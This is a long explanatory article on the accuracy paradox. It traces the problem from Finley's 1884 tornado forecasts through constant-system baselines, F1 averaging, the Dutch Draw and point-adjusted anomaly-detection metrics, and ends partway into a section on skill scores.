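# How a system that always gives the same answer can score well on tests for rare events

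## Why always answering "no" can look like success

A detector is a system that answers yes or no to whether some event is present or about to happen. Often the event is rare, such as an avalanche on a given slope or a disease in a mostly healthy population. The simplest measure of a detector is its accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. When the event is rare, a system that answers "no" every time is wrong only in the few cases where the event occurs, so its accuracy is close to 100% even though it detects nothing. Machine learning researchers call this the accuracy paradox. A system that gives the same answer whatever its input is a constant system, and a yes/no question allows two of them, always-no and always-yes.

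Weather forecasters ran into the problem in 1884. From March to May of that year Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast tornadoes for 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains. Twice a day Finley declared conditions in each district favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. A "favorable" forecast counted as right if at least one funnel cloud clearly passed through the district in that time. Finley published the results by month in July, and Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled them into one table:

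| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months later, the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert replied in the same journal that one could equal or excel Finley "without any study of the meteorological record" by forecasting no tornado for every district and every period (opening of the reply transcribed in Halbert, 2021, *Finley's Tornado Predictions*). That policy gives 2,752 correct forecasts out of 2,803, or 98.2%.

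A writer who signed only as "G." had already made the point in a letter in *Science* in August, writing that "An ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that G. was Gilbert but has found nothing to confirm it.

The percentages spread more widely than the objection to them. In May 1886, the New Zealand Times article *Predicting Tornadoes* reported that 3,201 of 3,228 "predictions of tornadoes" made in 1884 had come true. It counted only 38 forecasts from April and June 1884 that a tornado would occur, and 18 of those were right. Nearly all of the 3,228 must have been forecasts that no tornado would occur.

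### The confusion matrix and the measures built on it

The four inner cells of Finley's table form a confusion matrix, which counts each combination of a system's answer and the actual outcome. Meteorologists and statisticians usually call it a contingency table. The outcome the system looks for is the positive class, even if it is unwelcome, and everything else is the negative class. Finley had 28 true positives (TP), 72 false positives or false alarms (FP), 23 false negatives or misses (FN) and 2,680 true negatives (TN). Six measures can be calculated from these counts.

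| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Finley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all cases that are positive | (TP + FN) / all | 51 / 2,803 = 0.018 |
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are correct | (TP + TN) / all | 2,708 / 2,803 = 0.966 |
| Recall | Share of positive cases that the system flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 28 / 51 = 0.55 |
| Specificity | Share of negative cases that the system leaves unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) | 2,680 / 2,752 = 0.974 |
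| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are positive | TP / (TP + FP) | 28 / 100 = 0.28 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 56 / 151 = 0.37 |

Recall and specificity each use one column of the table, which contains cases with the same true class. Precision uses the top row, which contains the cases where Finley raised the alarm. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Because a harmonic mean lies nearer the smaller of two numbers, a detector must do well on both to get a high F1.

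The formula for F1 does not include true negatives. If Finley had added 10,000 correct forecasts of "no tornado" for midwinter, his accuracy would have risen from 96.6% to 99.3%, but his recall, precision and F1 would not have changed.

Different fields use different names for these measures, and sometimes the same name for different formulas. Prevalence is also called the base rate or class prior. Recall is also called sensitivity, the true positive rate or, in forecasting, the probability of detection. "Hit rate" is ambiguous. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, uses it for recall, whereas Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, list it as a name for accuracy. Finley's forecasts have a hit rate of 55% under the first definition and 97% under the second.

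The term "false alarm rate" can be similarly misleading. Stephenson uses it for the share of tornado-free cases that drew an alarm (72 of 2,752, or 2.6%). The false alarm *ratio* is the share of alarms that proved false. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, an Australian reference page on forecast verification, gives the ratio as 72%. Readers should check the formula before interpreting a score published under one of these names.

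### How the common class decides accuracy

A short derivation shows where Finley's 96.6% came from. Split the correct answers by class:

accuracy = TP / all + TN / all

The first term equals the share of cases that are positive multiplied by the share of those cases that the system flagged, which is prevalence × recall. By the same step, the second term is the share of cases that are negative multiplied by the share of those that the system left alone. So:

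**accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity**

Accuracy is thus an average of recall and specificity, weighted by the shares of events and non-events in the test data. Finley's accuracy was 0.018 × 0.549 + 0.982 × 0.974, or about 0.010 + 0.956 = 0.966. Correct tornado predictions contributed about 1 of those 96.6 percentage points, and they would have contributed only 1.8 if Finley had predicted every tornado.

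A system that always answers "no" has a recall of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its accuracy is 1 minus the prevalence, or 98.2% here. Its accuracy increases as the event becomes rarer.

Because there were 2,752 negative cases and only 51 positive ones, a change of one percentage point in specificity affects accuracy as much as a change of 54 points in recall. Finley's recall was 55 points higher than always-no's, which raised accuracy by 1.0 point, but his specificity was 2.6 points lower, which reduced accuracy by 2.6 points. The net loss of 1.6 points accounts for the whole gap between always-no's accuracy of 98.2% and Finley's 96.6%.

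Counting cases gives the same result. Changing an always-no system's answer to "yes" gains one correct answer if the case is positive and loses one if it is negative. A detector therefore beats always-no on accuracy only if its true positives outnumber its false positives, meaning its precision exceeds one half. Finley had 28 hits and 72 false alarms, so he finished 44 correct answers behind always-no, for the reason Ebert and Milne also give.

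Prevalence determines how hard that rule is to satisfy, even though it does not appear in the rule. With Finley's recall, a forecaster would have needed a specificity of about 99% to match the accuracy of always answering "no", because even a small error rate on the 2,752 cases without a tornado produces more false alarms than there were tornadoes.

Murphy reproduces Finley's monthly figures, so the comparison can be made four times. The always-no column below is calculated from the number of positive cases in each set.

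| Forecasts | Positive cases | Hits | False alarms | Finley's accuracy | Always-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8-hour | 13 | 6 | 37 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| April, 8-hour | 14 | 11 | 14 | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| May, 8-hour | 14 | 8 | 2 | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| May, 16-hour | 10 | 3 | 19 | 95.2% | 98.1% |

Gilbert wrote that the uniform forecast beat Finley in each of the published periods. That is not quite right: in May's 8-hour set Finley had eight hits against two false alarms and came out ahead, 550 correct to 544. (If by "periods" Gilbert meant months, the claim survives, since May's two sets together have 11 hits and 21 false alarms.)

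In April, Finley caught 11 of 14 tornado cases, the best recall of the four sets, but still got three fewer answers right than always-no. In the May set where he beat always-no, he caught only 8 of 14 but did better overall because he raised fewer false alarms.

Discarding tornado forecasts at random would even have raised Finley's accuracy. Stephenson considers what would have happened if Finley had tossed a coin before each tornado forecast and issued it only on heads. He does this to bring the number of tornado forecasts down to the number of tornadoes, and the adjusted table has 14 hits, 37 false alarms, 37 misses and 2,715 correct "no" forecasts. Recall falls by half, from 0.55 to 0.27, while accuracy rises from 96.6% to 97.4%. The change uses no information about the weather, and discarding the remaining tornado forecasts too would raise accuracy to 98.2%, the score for always answering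 "no". A forecaster paid for accuracy would therefore have an incentive to discard them all. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop measuring what it did once people use it as a target.

Myrick Doolittle, a mathematician who joined the argument over Finley's figures, thought nothing valuable could come from averaging success rates over "heterogeneous classes of predictions" (1888, quoted in Murphy). Finley's "tornado" forecasts were right 28% of the time and his "no tornado" forecasts 99.1% of the time. There were 27 times as many "no tornado" forecasts, so their success rate almost entirely determined the average.

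### Why Finley's forecasts still carried information

Despite all this, Gilbert said that Finley's forecasts showed encouraging progress.

The natural test is to compare Finley with someone who assigns the same number of tornado forecasts, 100, at random to the 2,803 occasions. Each forecast has a 51 in 2,803 chance of matching a tornado, so the expected number of hits is 100 × 51 / 2,803, or 1.82. Finley had 28, which Ebert and Milne describe as a little over 15 times the number expected by chance. Dividing Finley's precision, 0.28, by the prevalence, 0.018, gives the same ratio.

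The random forecaster would have an accuracy of about 94.7%, compared with 96.6% for Finley and 98.2% for always answering "no". Finley ranks second, even though his were the only forecasts of the three that used any knowledge of tornadoes. The other two methods differ only in how often they answer "yes", and when the event is rare, answering "yes" less often is enough to score higher.

A resident of one of the 18 districts could also have learned more from Finley's forecasts than from always-no. The chance of a tornado in a given period was 28% after Finley forecast one and 0.9% after he forecast none. With always-no, as with no forecast at all, the resident would have known only the overall chance of 1.8%, however accurate always-no was.

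Stephenson used the odds ratio to test whether Finley's 28 hits could have been luck. This ratio divides the odds that Finley raised an alarm when a tornado came by the odds that he raised one when none did. It is about 45, whereas forecasts unrelated to the weather would give about 1. Its logarithm, which suits a significance test, is 3.81 with a standard error of 0.31, putting it about 12 standard errors from the 0 expected by chance. The calculation generously treats the 2,803 forecasts as independent, even though one storm system can affect neighboring districts on the same afternoon, but the margin is wide enough to allow for a large correction.

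The observations were also imperfect, which probably raised always-no's score. Finley had more than 800 reporting stations and considered them too few for the territory. If a tornado passed unseen through a district where he had forecast one, the table counts his forecast as a false alarm and would count always-no's as correct. Stephenson suspects that gaps in the network, more than a fault in the method, explain why Finley forecast tornadoes about twice as often as observers reported them.

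Scoring by district also put forecasters who predicted tornadoes at a disadvantage. Hazen complained in *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (written in 1885, printed in 1887) that a tornado touching down five miles outside the district named in the forecast counted as two errors, a false alarm in the named district and a miss in the next. A forecaster who always answered "no" would have been marked down only for the miss.

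None of this shows whether the forecasts were worth issuing. Stephenson distinguishes skill, a real association between forecasts and events, from value to a particular user, which depends on the user's losses from a missed tornado and from a needless alarm. Ebert and Milne consider a miss usually far more serious than a false alarm, which makes a measure that favors "no" forecasts even less suitable for severe events.

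Choosing a better measure was also difficult. Hazen notes that Finley claimed a score of over 97% for forecasts that Gilbert scored at 23%. Gilbert divided the 28 hits by the 123 cases in which a tornado was either forecast or observed, leaving out the 2,680 cases with neither. Gilbert and the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce went on to propose scores that discount the success a forecaster could achieve by chance.

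### The accuracy paradox, then and now

The name "accuracy paradox" is much newer than the observation. Bruckhaus (2006) used it in *The Accuracy Paradox* while urging analysts to give up accuracy in favor of precision and recall. Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno (2014), in *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful*, state the general form, that a model with lower accuracy may have greater predictive power than one with higher accuracy. This is not a contradiction, because how often an answer is right and how much it tells you about the case are separate questions. The results differ this much only when the classes are badly unbalanced.

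Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno generated confusion matrices for problems with two, three and four classes. For each matrix, they computed the mutual information between answers and true classes, which measures how much knowing the answer reduces uncertainty about the true class. Some matrices had high accuracy but little or no mutual information. With more than two classes, the equivalent of always answering "no" is the majority classifier, which assigns every case to the most common class.

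In *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning*, Ombiro (2026) trained models to tell from a home's single electricity meter whether a particular appliance was on at a given moment. The data came from 20 British households. Ombiro tried seven types of model, two sets of input features and four ways of handling class imbalance on each of five appliances, which gave 270 working combinations. Accuracy exceeded F1 in all of them, with an average accuracy of 0.862 and an average F1 of 0.278.

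The microwave was the rarest appliance, on in 0.38% of the samples. Two of the models, given only the total power and the hour of the day and no correction for imbalance, identified no microwave use in any of five rounds of testing. Their F1 was 0, but their accuracy was 0.996, the same as that of a system that always answers "no" (1 − 0.0038). These trained models came from families that did far better elsewhere in the study, but on this task they in practice always answered "no".

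Ombiro also lists the detector with the highest F1 for each appliance. The comparison below shows those results beside the accuracy of a system that always answers "off", calculated from each appliance's prevalence.

| Appliance | Prevalence of "on" | Always "off": accuracy | Best detector: accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 31.5% | 0.685 | 0.626 | 0.444 | 0.746 |
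| Dishwasher | 4.73% | 0.953 | 0.966 | 0.790 | 0.378 |
| Washing machine | 3.14% | 0.969 | 0.976 | 0.690 | 0.433 |
| Kettle | 0.62% | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.779 | 0.450 |
| Microwave | 0.38% | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.276 | 0.444 |

The best microwave detector found 44% of the moments when the microwave was on, with a precision of 0.276, close to Finley's 0.28. Yet its accuracy, 0.992, was lower than that of the two models that found nothing. The rule about precision holds throughout the table. The three detectors with a precision above one half were more accurate than always answering "off", and the other two were less accurate.

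One of the losers is the fridge detector, and fridges are on almost a third of the time, so the event need not be very rare for a working detector to fall behind a constant answer. (All these scores come from tests in which the same houses supplied both training and test data. In houses that the models had never seen, F1 averaged over the appliances was lower, 0.447 against 0.548.)

In the kettle row, a detector that caught 45% of kettle use and was right in 78% of its alarms had an accuracy of 0.996. The two models that never detected the microwave had the same accuracy, so comparing published accuracy figures can be misleading.

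## Working out what a constant system would score

Gilbert needed only Finley's published counts to show what a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have scored. The same check works on any test set and is worth doing before looking at the model's score. It involves counting the cases and the positives, then computing the chosen metric for three systems that ignore their input: one that always answers "no", one that always answers "yes", and one that answers "yes" to a set number of randomly chosen cases. The highest of these three scores is the baseline against which to judge the model's score.

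Take a test set of 10,000 cases, 100 of them positive, so that the prevalence is 1%. A detector catches 90 of the 100 and raises 495 false alarms:

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector gives 90 + 9,405 = 9,495 correct answers, an accuracy of 94.95%. Always-no gives 9,900, or 99%. Anyone going by accuracy would choose always-no over the detector, although the detector finds nine in ten positives and narrows 10,000 cases down to 585. F1 reverses the order, with 0.263 for the detector and 0 for always-no. Always-yes gets an F1 of 0.020, so a constant system can score slightly above zero.

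As with Finley, a fair comparison is with a random system that flags as many cases as the detector does, here 585. That system would get 5.85 hits on average, while the detector gets 90, about 15 times as many.

The general formulas depend only on the prevalence π and the share q of all cases that the random flagger flags. The flagger's scores are averages over many draws.

| Measure | Always-no | Always-yes | Random flagger |
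|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 − π | π | qπ + (1 − q)(1 − π) |
| Recall | 0 | 1 | q |
| Specificity | 1 | 0 | 1 − q |
| Precision | undefined (0/0) | π | π |
| F1 | 0 | 2π / (1 + π) | 2qπ / (q + π) |

With π = 0.01 and q = 0.0585, they give:

| Measure | Always-no | Always-yes | Random, 585 flags | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9900 | 0.0100 | 0.9327 | 0.9495 |
| Recall | 0 | 1 | 0.059 | 0.900 |
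| Specificity | 1 | 0 | 0.942 | 0.950 |
| Precision | undefined | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.154 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.263 |

A system that always answers yes has perfect recall, and one that always answers no has perfect specificity, so neither figure means much when a paper reports it alone. A precision of 0.154 is about 15 times the 0.010 that a system would get by flagging every case, even though it looks poor by itself.

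Papers often leave out the prevalence, but a reader can recover it from accuracy, precision and recall. For every positive case in the data, a detector with recall r and precision p makes on average 1 − r misses and r(1 − p)/p false alarms. Dividing the overall error rate by that sum gives the prevalence:

π = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − r + r(1 − p)/p)

For the detector above, this gives 0.0505 / (0.1 + 4.95) = 0.01. Ombiro's washing-machine detector has an accuracy of 0.976, a precision of 0.690 and a recall of 0.433, which gives an estimate of 3.15%. The true figure is 3.14%. The estimate gets rougher as accuracy nears 1, because rounding then makes up more of the error rate.

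### The F1 of always answering "yes"

Always-yes flags every positive case, so its recall is 1. It also flags everything else, so its precision is the share of positives in the data, π. The harmonic mean of the two is

**F1 = 2 × π × 1 / (π + 1) = 2π / (1 + π)**

The counts agree: 100 true positives, 9,900 false positives and no misses give 200 / 10,100 = 0.020. The floor rises quickly with prevalence.

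| Prevalence | F1 of always-yes | Accuracy of the better constant system |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.020 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.182 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.667 | 0.50 |
| 67% | 0.802 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.947 | 0.90 |

For a rare event, a system that always says "yes" gets an F1 of roughly twice the prevalence, which is low enough to ignore. This baseline becomes a problem when positives are common. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) discusses how to interpret a model's F1 of 0.8 on a test set. At a prevalence of 1% that score would be excellent, but at 67% a system that always says "yes" also gets about 0.8.

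### Swapping the positive class

F1 leaves out true negatives, so it depends heavily on which class is called positive. Suppose someone codes the 9,900 uneventful cases as positive without changing the detector's answers. The detector now has 9,405 true positives, 10 false positives (events it labeled uneventful) and 495 false negatives, so its F1 is 18,810 / 19,315 = 0.974. The prevalence of the new positive class is 99%, so the system that always reports "no event" scores 1.98 / 1.99 = 0.995.

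| Positive class | Detector | Always "no event" | Always "event" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 0.263 | 0 | 0.020 |
| No event | 0.974 | 0.995 | 0 |

The detector's F1 almost quadruples, but it goes from 13 times the best constant score to below it. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, note that researchers have used F1 to evaluate the sorting of tumors into benign and malignant, where both kinds of error are serious. In software, the choice of positive class can depend only on how somebody coded the labels. The *f1_score* function in scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, treats the class labeled 1 as positive unless the user specifies another.

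### Averaging F1 over both classes

Many papers average F1 over both classes instead of choosing one as positive. At a prevalence of 1%, a system that always answers "no" scores between 0.497 and 0.990, depending on which of the three common averaging methods the paper uses.

Micro-F1 pools the true positives, false positives and false negatives of both classes before applying the formula. Always-no has 9,900 correct answers, which are true positives for the "no event" class. Each of its 100 mistakes is a false positive for the "no event" class and a false negative for the "event" class. Micro-F1 is therefore 19,800 / (19,800 + 100 + 100) = 0.99. Accuracy is also 0.99, because the two are always equal when every case gets exactly one answer and the average includes every class.

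Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes, weighted by each class's share of the cases, which gives 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.985. Macro-F1 weights the two classes equally, which gives (0.995 + 0) / 2 = 0.497.

| Score | Always-no | Always-yes | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of the event class | 0 | 0.020 | 0.263 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.950 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.985 | 0.0002 | 0.967 |
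| Macro-F1 | 0.497 | 0.010 | 0.618 |

Of the three averages, only macro-F1 ranks the detector above always-no. But at prevalence π, always-no still gets a macro-F1 of (1 − π) / (2 − π), which is close to 0.5 for a rare event and falls to 0.333 when the classes are balanced. A macro-F1 of 0.50 on a rare event may therefore come from a system that has never detected one. If a paper reports "F1 = 0.98" without naming the average, the reader cannot tell whether the score is excellent or worse than that of a constant system.

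Micro-F1 behaves differently when a case can carry any number of labels, as when an indexer tags a medical article with subject terms. The pooled counts then leave out true negatives, so a system that never assigns a label scores 0. But Lipton and colleagues show that answering "no" every time on one rare label barely lowers micro-F1, because the few misses add little to the pooled counts, which come mostly from the common labels.

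### When the formula divides by zero

Always-no flags nothing, so its precision is zero divided by zero. F1 is therefore also undefined when calculated as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but the formula written in counts, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), gives 0 / 100 = 0. The two formulas agree whenever both are defined. The journal version of *The Dutch Draw* (2024) treats F1 as undefined for any system that flags nothing.

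The version in counts is also undefined when the data contain no positives and the system flags none. In that case, scikit-learn returns 0 with a warning by default, but the user can choose 1 instead, or a marker that excludes the score from any average.

The way undefined F1 scores are counted can decide which system scores higher. Suppose an evaluator scores each of ten days of monitoring separately and averages the F1 scores, and events occur on only two of the days. Always-no scores 0 on those two days, and its score is undefined on the eight quiet ones. A good detector catches every event with no false alarms on the two eventful days, for an F1 of 1, but raises one false alarm on each quiet day, for an F1 of 0. The detector averages 0.2 however undefined scores are counted. Always-no averages 0 if they count as 0 or are dropped, and 0.8 if they count as 1. Counting them as 1 is reasonable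 because "no" is the right answer on a quiet day, but the average then mostly measures how many days were quiet.

Conventions also change between versions of the same software. An older edition of scikit-learn's *f1_score* page describes the F-score as undefined whenever precision or recall is undefined, which is always the case when a system flags nothing. Undefined scores were set to 0 by default then too, so most users would have seen no difference. But if an evaluator using that definition leaves undefined scores out of the average, always-no gets a macro-F1 of 0.995 instead of 0.497, because only the "no event" class remains.

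Replacing every undefined value with 0 is not safe either. In *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification*, Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023) point out that 0 is the best possible score on a measure where lower is better. The detector's false alarm ratio, for example, is 495 / 585, or 85%. Always-no raises no alarms, so replacing its undefined ratio with 0 would give it a perfect score. Pries and colleagues instead use the measure's worst possible value, so an undefined score never benefits a system.

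### The Dutch Draw

Always answering no and always answering yes are the two simplest ways to ignore the input, but another way might score higher. Van de Bijl and colleagues settle whether one does, for a whole family of systems, using a baseline they call the Dutch Draw.

The family contains one system for each value of θ from 0 to 1, where θ is the share of cases the system flags. On a test set of M cases, P of them positive, the system flags M × θ cases at random, rounded to a whole number. Setting θ to 0 gives the always-no system, setting it to 1 gives the always-yes system, and setting it to 0.0585 gives the random flagger compared with the detector above.

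Next comes the expected score of each member. The number of hits follows a hypergeometric distribution, like the number of aces in a hand dealt from a shuffled deck, and its average is θP. Because the number of flags and the number of positives are both fixed, the number of hits determines the other three cells of the confusion matrix. For F1, the denominator 2TP + FP + FN is the number of flagged cases plus the number of positives, Mθ + P, which does not depend on luck. So:

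expected F1 = 2θP / (Mθ + P)

The baseline is the best expected score that any θ can reach. To find it for F1, divide the top and bottom of the fraction by θ, which gives 2P / (M + P/θ). As θ rises, P/θ falls and the whole expression grows, so the maximum is at θ = 1. Always-yes therefore has the highest expected F1 in the family, 2P / (M + P), which is 2π / (1 + π) again. The reason is that extra random flags leave expected precision at the prevalence while recall keeps rising. Lipton and colleagues had proved the same thing in 2014 for a classifier that assigns every case the same probability, and they consider it undesirable behavior when positives are rare. (It matters most when someone sets a detector's threshold to maximize F1.)

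The best θ depends on the metric. For accuracy, it is 0 when positives are the minority and 1 when they are the majority. For balanced accuracy and some other chance-corrected scores, every θ gives the same expected score.

No system that ignores its input can beat the best Dutch Draw when scores are averaged over every possible ordering of the test set. Pries and colleagues prove this for every metric that does not depend on the order of the cases. They use the average because a fixed list of 10,000 answers also ignores the input, and one such list happens to match the labels exactly. They compare that list to a broken clock, which gives the correct time twice a day. The result holds because a list's average score depends only on how many of its answers are "yes".

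Van de Bijl and colleagues worked out the baseline for eight standard datasets from the archive at the University of California, Irvine:

| Dataset | Positives | Cases | Baseline accuracy | Baseline F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 5,289 | 45,211 | 0.883 | 0.209 |
| Occupancy Detection | 4,750 | 20,560 | 0.769 | 0.375 |
| Adult | 11,687 | 48,842 | 0.761 | 0.386 |
| Haberman's Survival | 81 | 306 | 0.735 | 0.419 |
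| LSVT Voice Rehabilitation | 42 | 126 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Wisconsin Cancer | 212 | 569 | 0.627 | 0.543 |
| Banknote Authentication | 610 | 1,372 | 0.555 | 0.616 |
| Cleveland Heart Disease | 139 | 303 | 0.541 | 0.629 |

(The text of the 2022 paper gives 0.629 as the F1 baseline for Bank Marketing, but that figure belongs to the heart-disease data. With 5,289 positives in 45,211 cases, the formula gives 0.209.)

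An F1 of 0.6 would be three times the baseline on the bank data but below the baseline on the heart data. Always answering no gives all eight accuracy baselines, and always answering yes gives all eight F1 baselines, so a paper that reports both metrics needs a different baseline system for each.

Van de Bijl and colleagues trained five common types of model on 90% of the heart-disease patients, using default settings, and tested them on the remaining 10%. The decision tree and the k-nearest-neighbors model, which classifies a patient by the most similar patients in the training data, scored below the baseline on both F1 and the threat score. The threat score is the ratio Gilbert used when he lowered Finley's score to 23%.

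The test set held only about 30 patients, so one or two different answers could have changed the ranking. A score below the baseline also doesn't prove that a model learned nothing. A detector that caught half of the heart-disease cases and correctly identified 80% of the healthy patients would plainly be informative, yet its F1 on these data would be 0.576, below the 0.629 for calling everyone ill. Van de Bijl and colleagues call scoring below the baseline "a major warning sign", which seems right. They also think the comparison is fair to models not tuned for F1, because beating the baseline is only a minimum requirement.

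### How random scores came to rival published anomaly detectors

The Dutch Draw does not cover metrics that depend on the order of the cases, and time-series anomaly detection relied on such a metric for years. This field looks for faults in streams of measurements, such as spacecraft telemetry or web server readings. Every time step has a label, and a fault usually lasts many steps. Under a rule called point adjustment, a detector that flags any step of a fault gets credit for all of them before the evaluator computes F1. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, traces the rule to a 2018 paper by Xu and colleagues. The motive for the rule is sensible, since an operator needs only one alarm per fault.

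The rule adds hits but doesn't remove false alarms. Suppose the 10,000 cases in the running example are consecutive readings from one sensor, and the 100 positives form a single unbroken fault. A system that flags 1% of the readings at random has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of flagging at least one step of the fault. If it does, it is credited with all 100 true positives. It also has about 99 false alarms, so its adjusted F1 is 200 / 299 = 0.67. The detector, which found 90 of the 100 steps, also gets credit for the 10 it missed, but it has 495 false alarms, so its adjusted F1 is only 200 / 695 = 0.29.

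The random flagger scores even higher when faults last longer. If 1,000 of the 10,000 readings were faulty, in five runs of 200, flagging 2% at random would have a 98% chance of catching each run and would give an adjusted F1 of about 0.91. Without adjustment, the F1 would be 0.03. Wagner, Nair and colleagues describe the same weakness in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025), noting that a single lucky guess is enough to catch a fault and becomes more likely as the fault gets longer.

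Exposing this problem takes a system that flags steps at random, because neither constant system's score changes. Always-no still gets 0, and always-yes still gets 2π / (1 + π), since it had already flagged every step and has no more credit to gain.

Kim and colleagues ran that check in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021). On five benchmark datasets, random anomaly scores produced adjusted F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.97, rivaling the best published methods. Without the adjustment, the range was 0.08 to 0.23, close to what a system that always answers yes would get. Lyu has since reproduced the effect on synthetic data, where random scores reached 0.89.

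In *Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2024), Sarfraz and colleagues complained that researchers still used point adjustment to evaluate almost all recent deep learning methods, often without clearly saying so. Some papers even listed adjusted scores beside unadjusted ones in the same table. In their own comparison, Sarfraz and colleagues found that simple neural networks and linear models outperformed many of the more elaborate methods.

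### What has replaced point adjustment

Kim and colleagues proposed a milder rule, PA%K, which credits the whole fault only if the detector flags at least K% of it. Other researchers designed metrics that allow for small errors in timing. Of these, VUS-PR (volume under the surface of precision–recall curves) is now the most often recommended. *LEAP* (2026), which presents a new detector, describes how VUS-PR is calculated. The evaluator puts a buffer around each fault, within which a flag earns partial credit that shrinks with distance. For each buffer width, the evaluator plots precision against recall at every threshold and measures the area under the curve. VUS-PR is the average of those areas.

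Until recently, most of the evidence that the new metrics resist random scores came from the people who proposed them. Lyu, who proposed none of them, tested them on 250 series with one fault each and a median prevalence of 0.34%. On each series, Lyu made 41 attempts using detectors with no skill, including random noise, random walks and one constant detector. Lyu counted a metric as inflated on a series if any of these attempts scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors.

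| Metric | Median score of one random attempt | Series inflated by one attempt | Series inflated by the best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1 | 0.68 | 11% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 0.60 | 4% | 60% |
| PA%K (K = 50) | 0.02 | 2% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 0.009 | 2% | 8% |

Affiliation-F1 gives credit for flags near a fault, and a detector could be off by four times the length of a typical fault and still score about as well as the best real one. VUS-ROC is built like VUS-PR but plots recall against the share of normal steps flagged. If someone does a single run and reports it, none of the four metrics is badly inflated. They differ when someone tries many random seeds and reports only the best result, which Lyu considers common in machine learning. For affiliation-F1, three attempts are enough to inflate the score on a quarter of the series.

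Repeated random attempts gain little on VUS-PR because a random score's VUS-PR is close to the prevalence and hardly varies from one attempt to the next. But on another benchmark, NAB, where the median prevalence is 10%, the best of 41 attempts still inflated VUS-PR on a quarter of the series. Lyu's six real detectors were also a fairly modest set, and stronger ones would be harder for a random score to match.

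Practice in 2026 is mixed. LEAP uses VUS-PR as its main measure, following a benchmark called TSB-AD, and still reports point-adjusted F1 so that readers can compare its results with the benchmark's. *ExCal* (2026), another new detector, lists point-adjusted F1 as one of nine measures, while *PaAno* (2026) uses ordinary F1, a range-based F1 and the two VUS measures. Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, a survey of the field, report that widely adopted metrics are biased toward inflated scores. There is no consensus on what an ideal replacement would do, either. Wagner and colleagues wrote down nine properties that a metric for this task should have and checked 37 existing metrics, none of which had all nine. (They left out metrics computed directly from scores, such as VUS-PR, and proposed two new ones that do satisfy their list.)

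Even the buffer in the VUS measures can raise a random detector's score. A wider buffer counts more of the series as partly positive, so a random score lands there more often. In Lyu's tests, a typical random attempt scored 0.50 on VUS-ROC without a buffer and 0.60 with one. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes to remove that gain by subtracting the score expected from a random detector and dividing by the difference between a perfect score and that expected score. A random detector then averages 0 however wide the buffer is.

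## Scores for yes/no answers that give a constant system nothing

What a constant system earns on accuracy or F1 changes with the prevalence, so a reader has to work out the baseline again for every test set. The alternative is to build the baseline into the score. Meteorologists call the result a skill score, and Ebert and Milne give this as one way of writing it:

skill = (actual score − score by chance) / (best possible score − score by chance)

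A forecaster who does no better than chance gets 0, and one who makes no mistakes gets 1. The formula doesn't specify which score to correct or what counts as chance. Between 1884 and 1888, three of Finley's critics each made these choices differently.

### The Gilbert, Heidke and Peirce scores

Gilbert began with the hits. Finley's 100 tornado forecasts, placed at random, would have matched 1.82 tornadoes on average, so Gilbert credited Finley's skill with 28 − 1.82 = 26.18 hits. He took the same 1.82 off the 123 cases in which a tornado was either forecast or observed:

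Gilbert score = (28 − 1.82) / (123 − 1.82) = 0.216

Doolittle applied the correction to accuracy in 1888. Random forecasts would have produced 1.82 hits and 2,653.82 correct "no tornado" forecasts, or 2,655.64 correct answers in all, while Finley had 2,708:

Heidke score = (2,708 − 2,655.64) / (2,803 − 2,655.64) = 0.355

Doolittle saw no scientific value in this number and offered it only to criticize Gilbert. It is now named after the meteorologist Heidke, though Murphy points out that Doolittle had it almost 40 years earlier. For two classes, the score is the same as Cohen's kappa, which researchers in many fields use to measure agreement between two raters.

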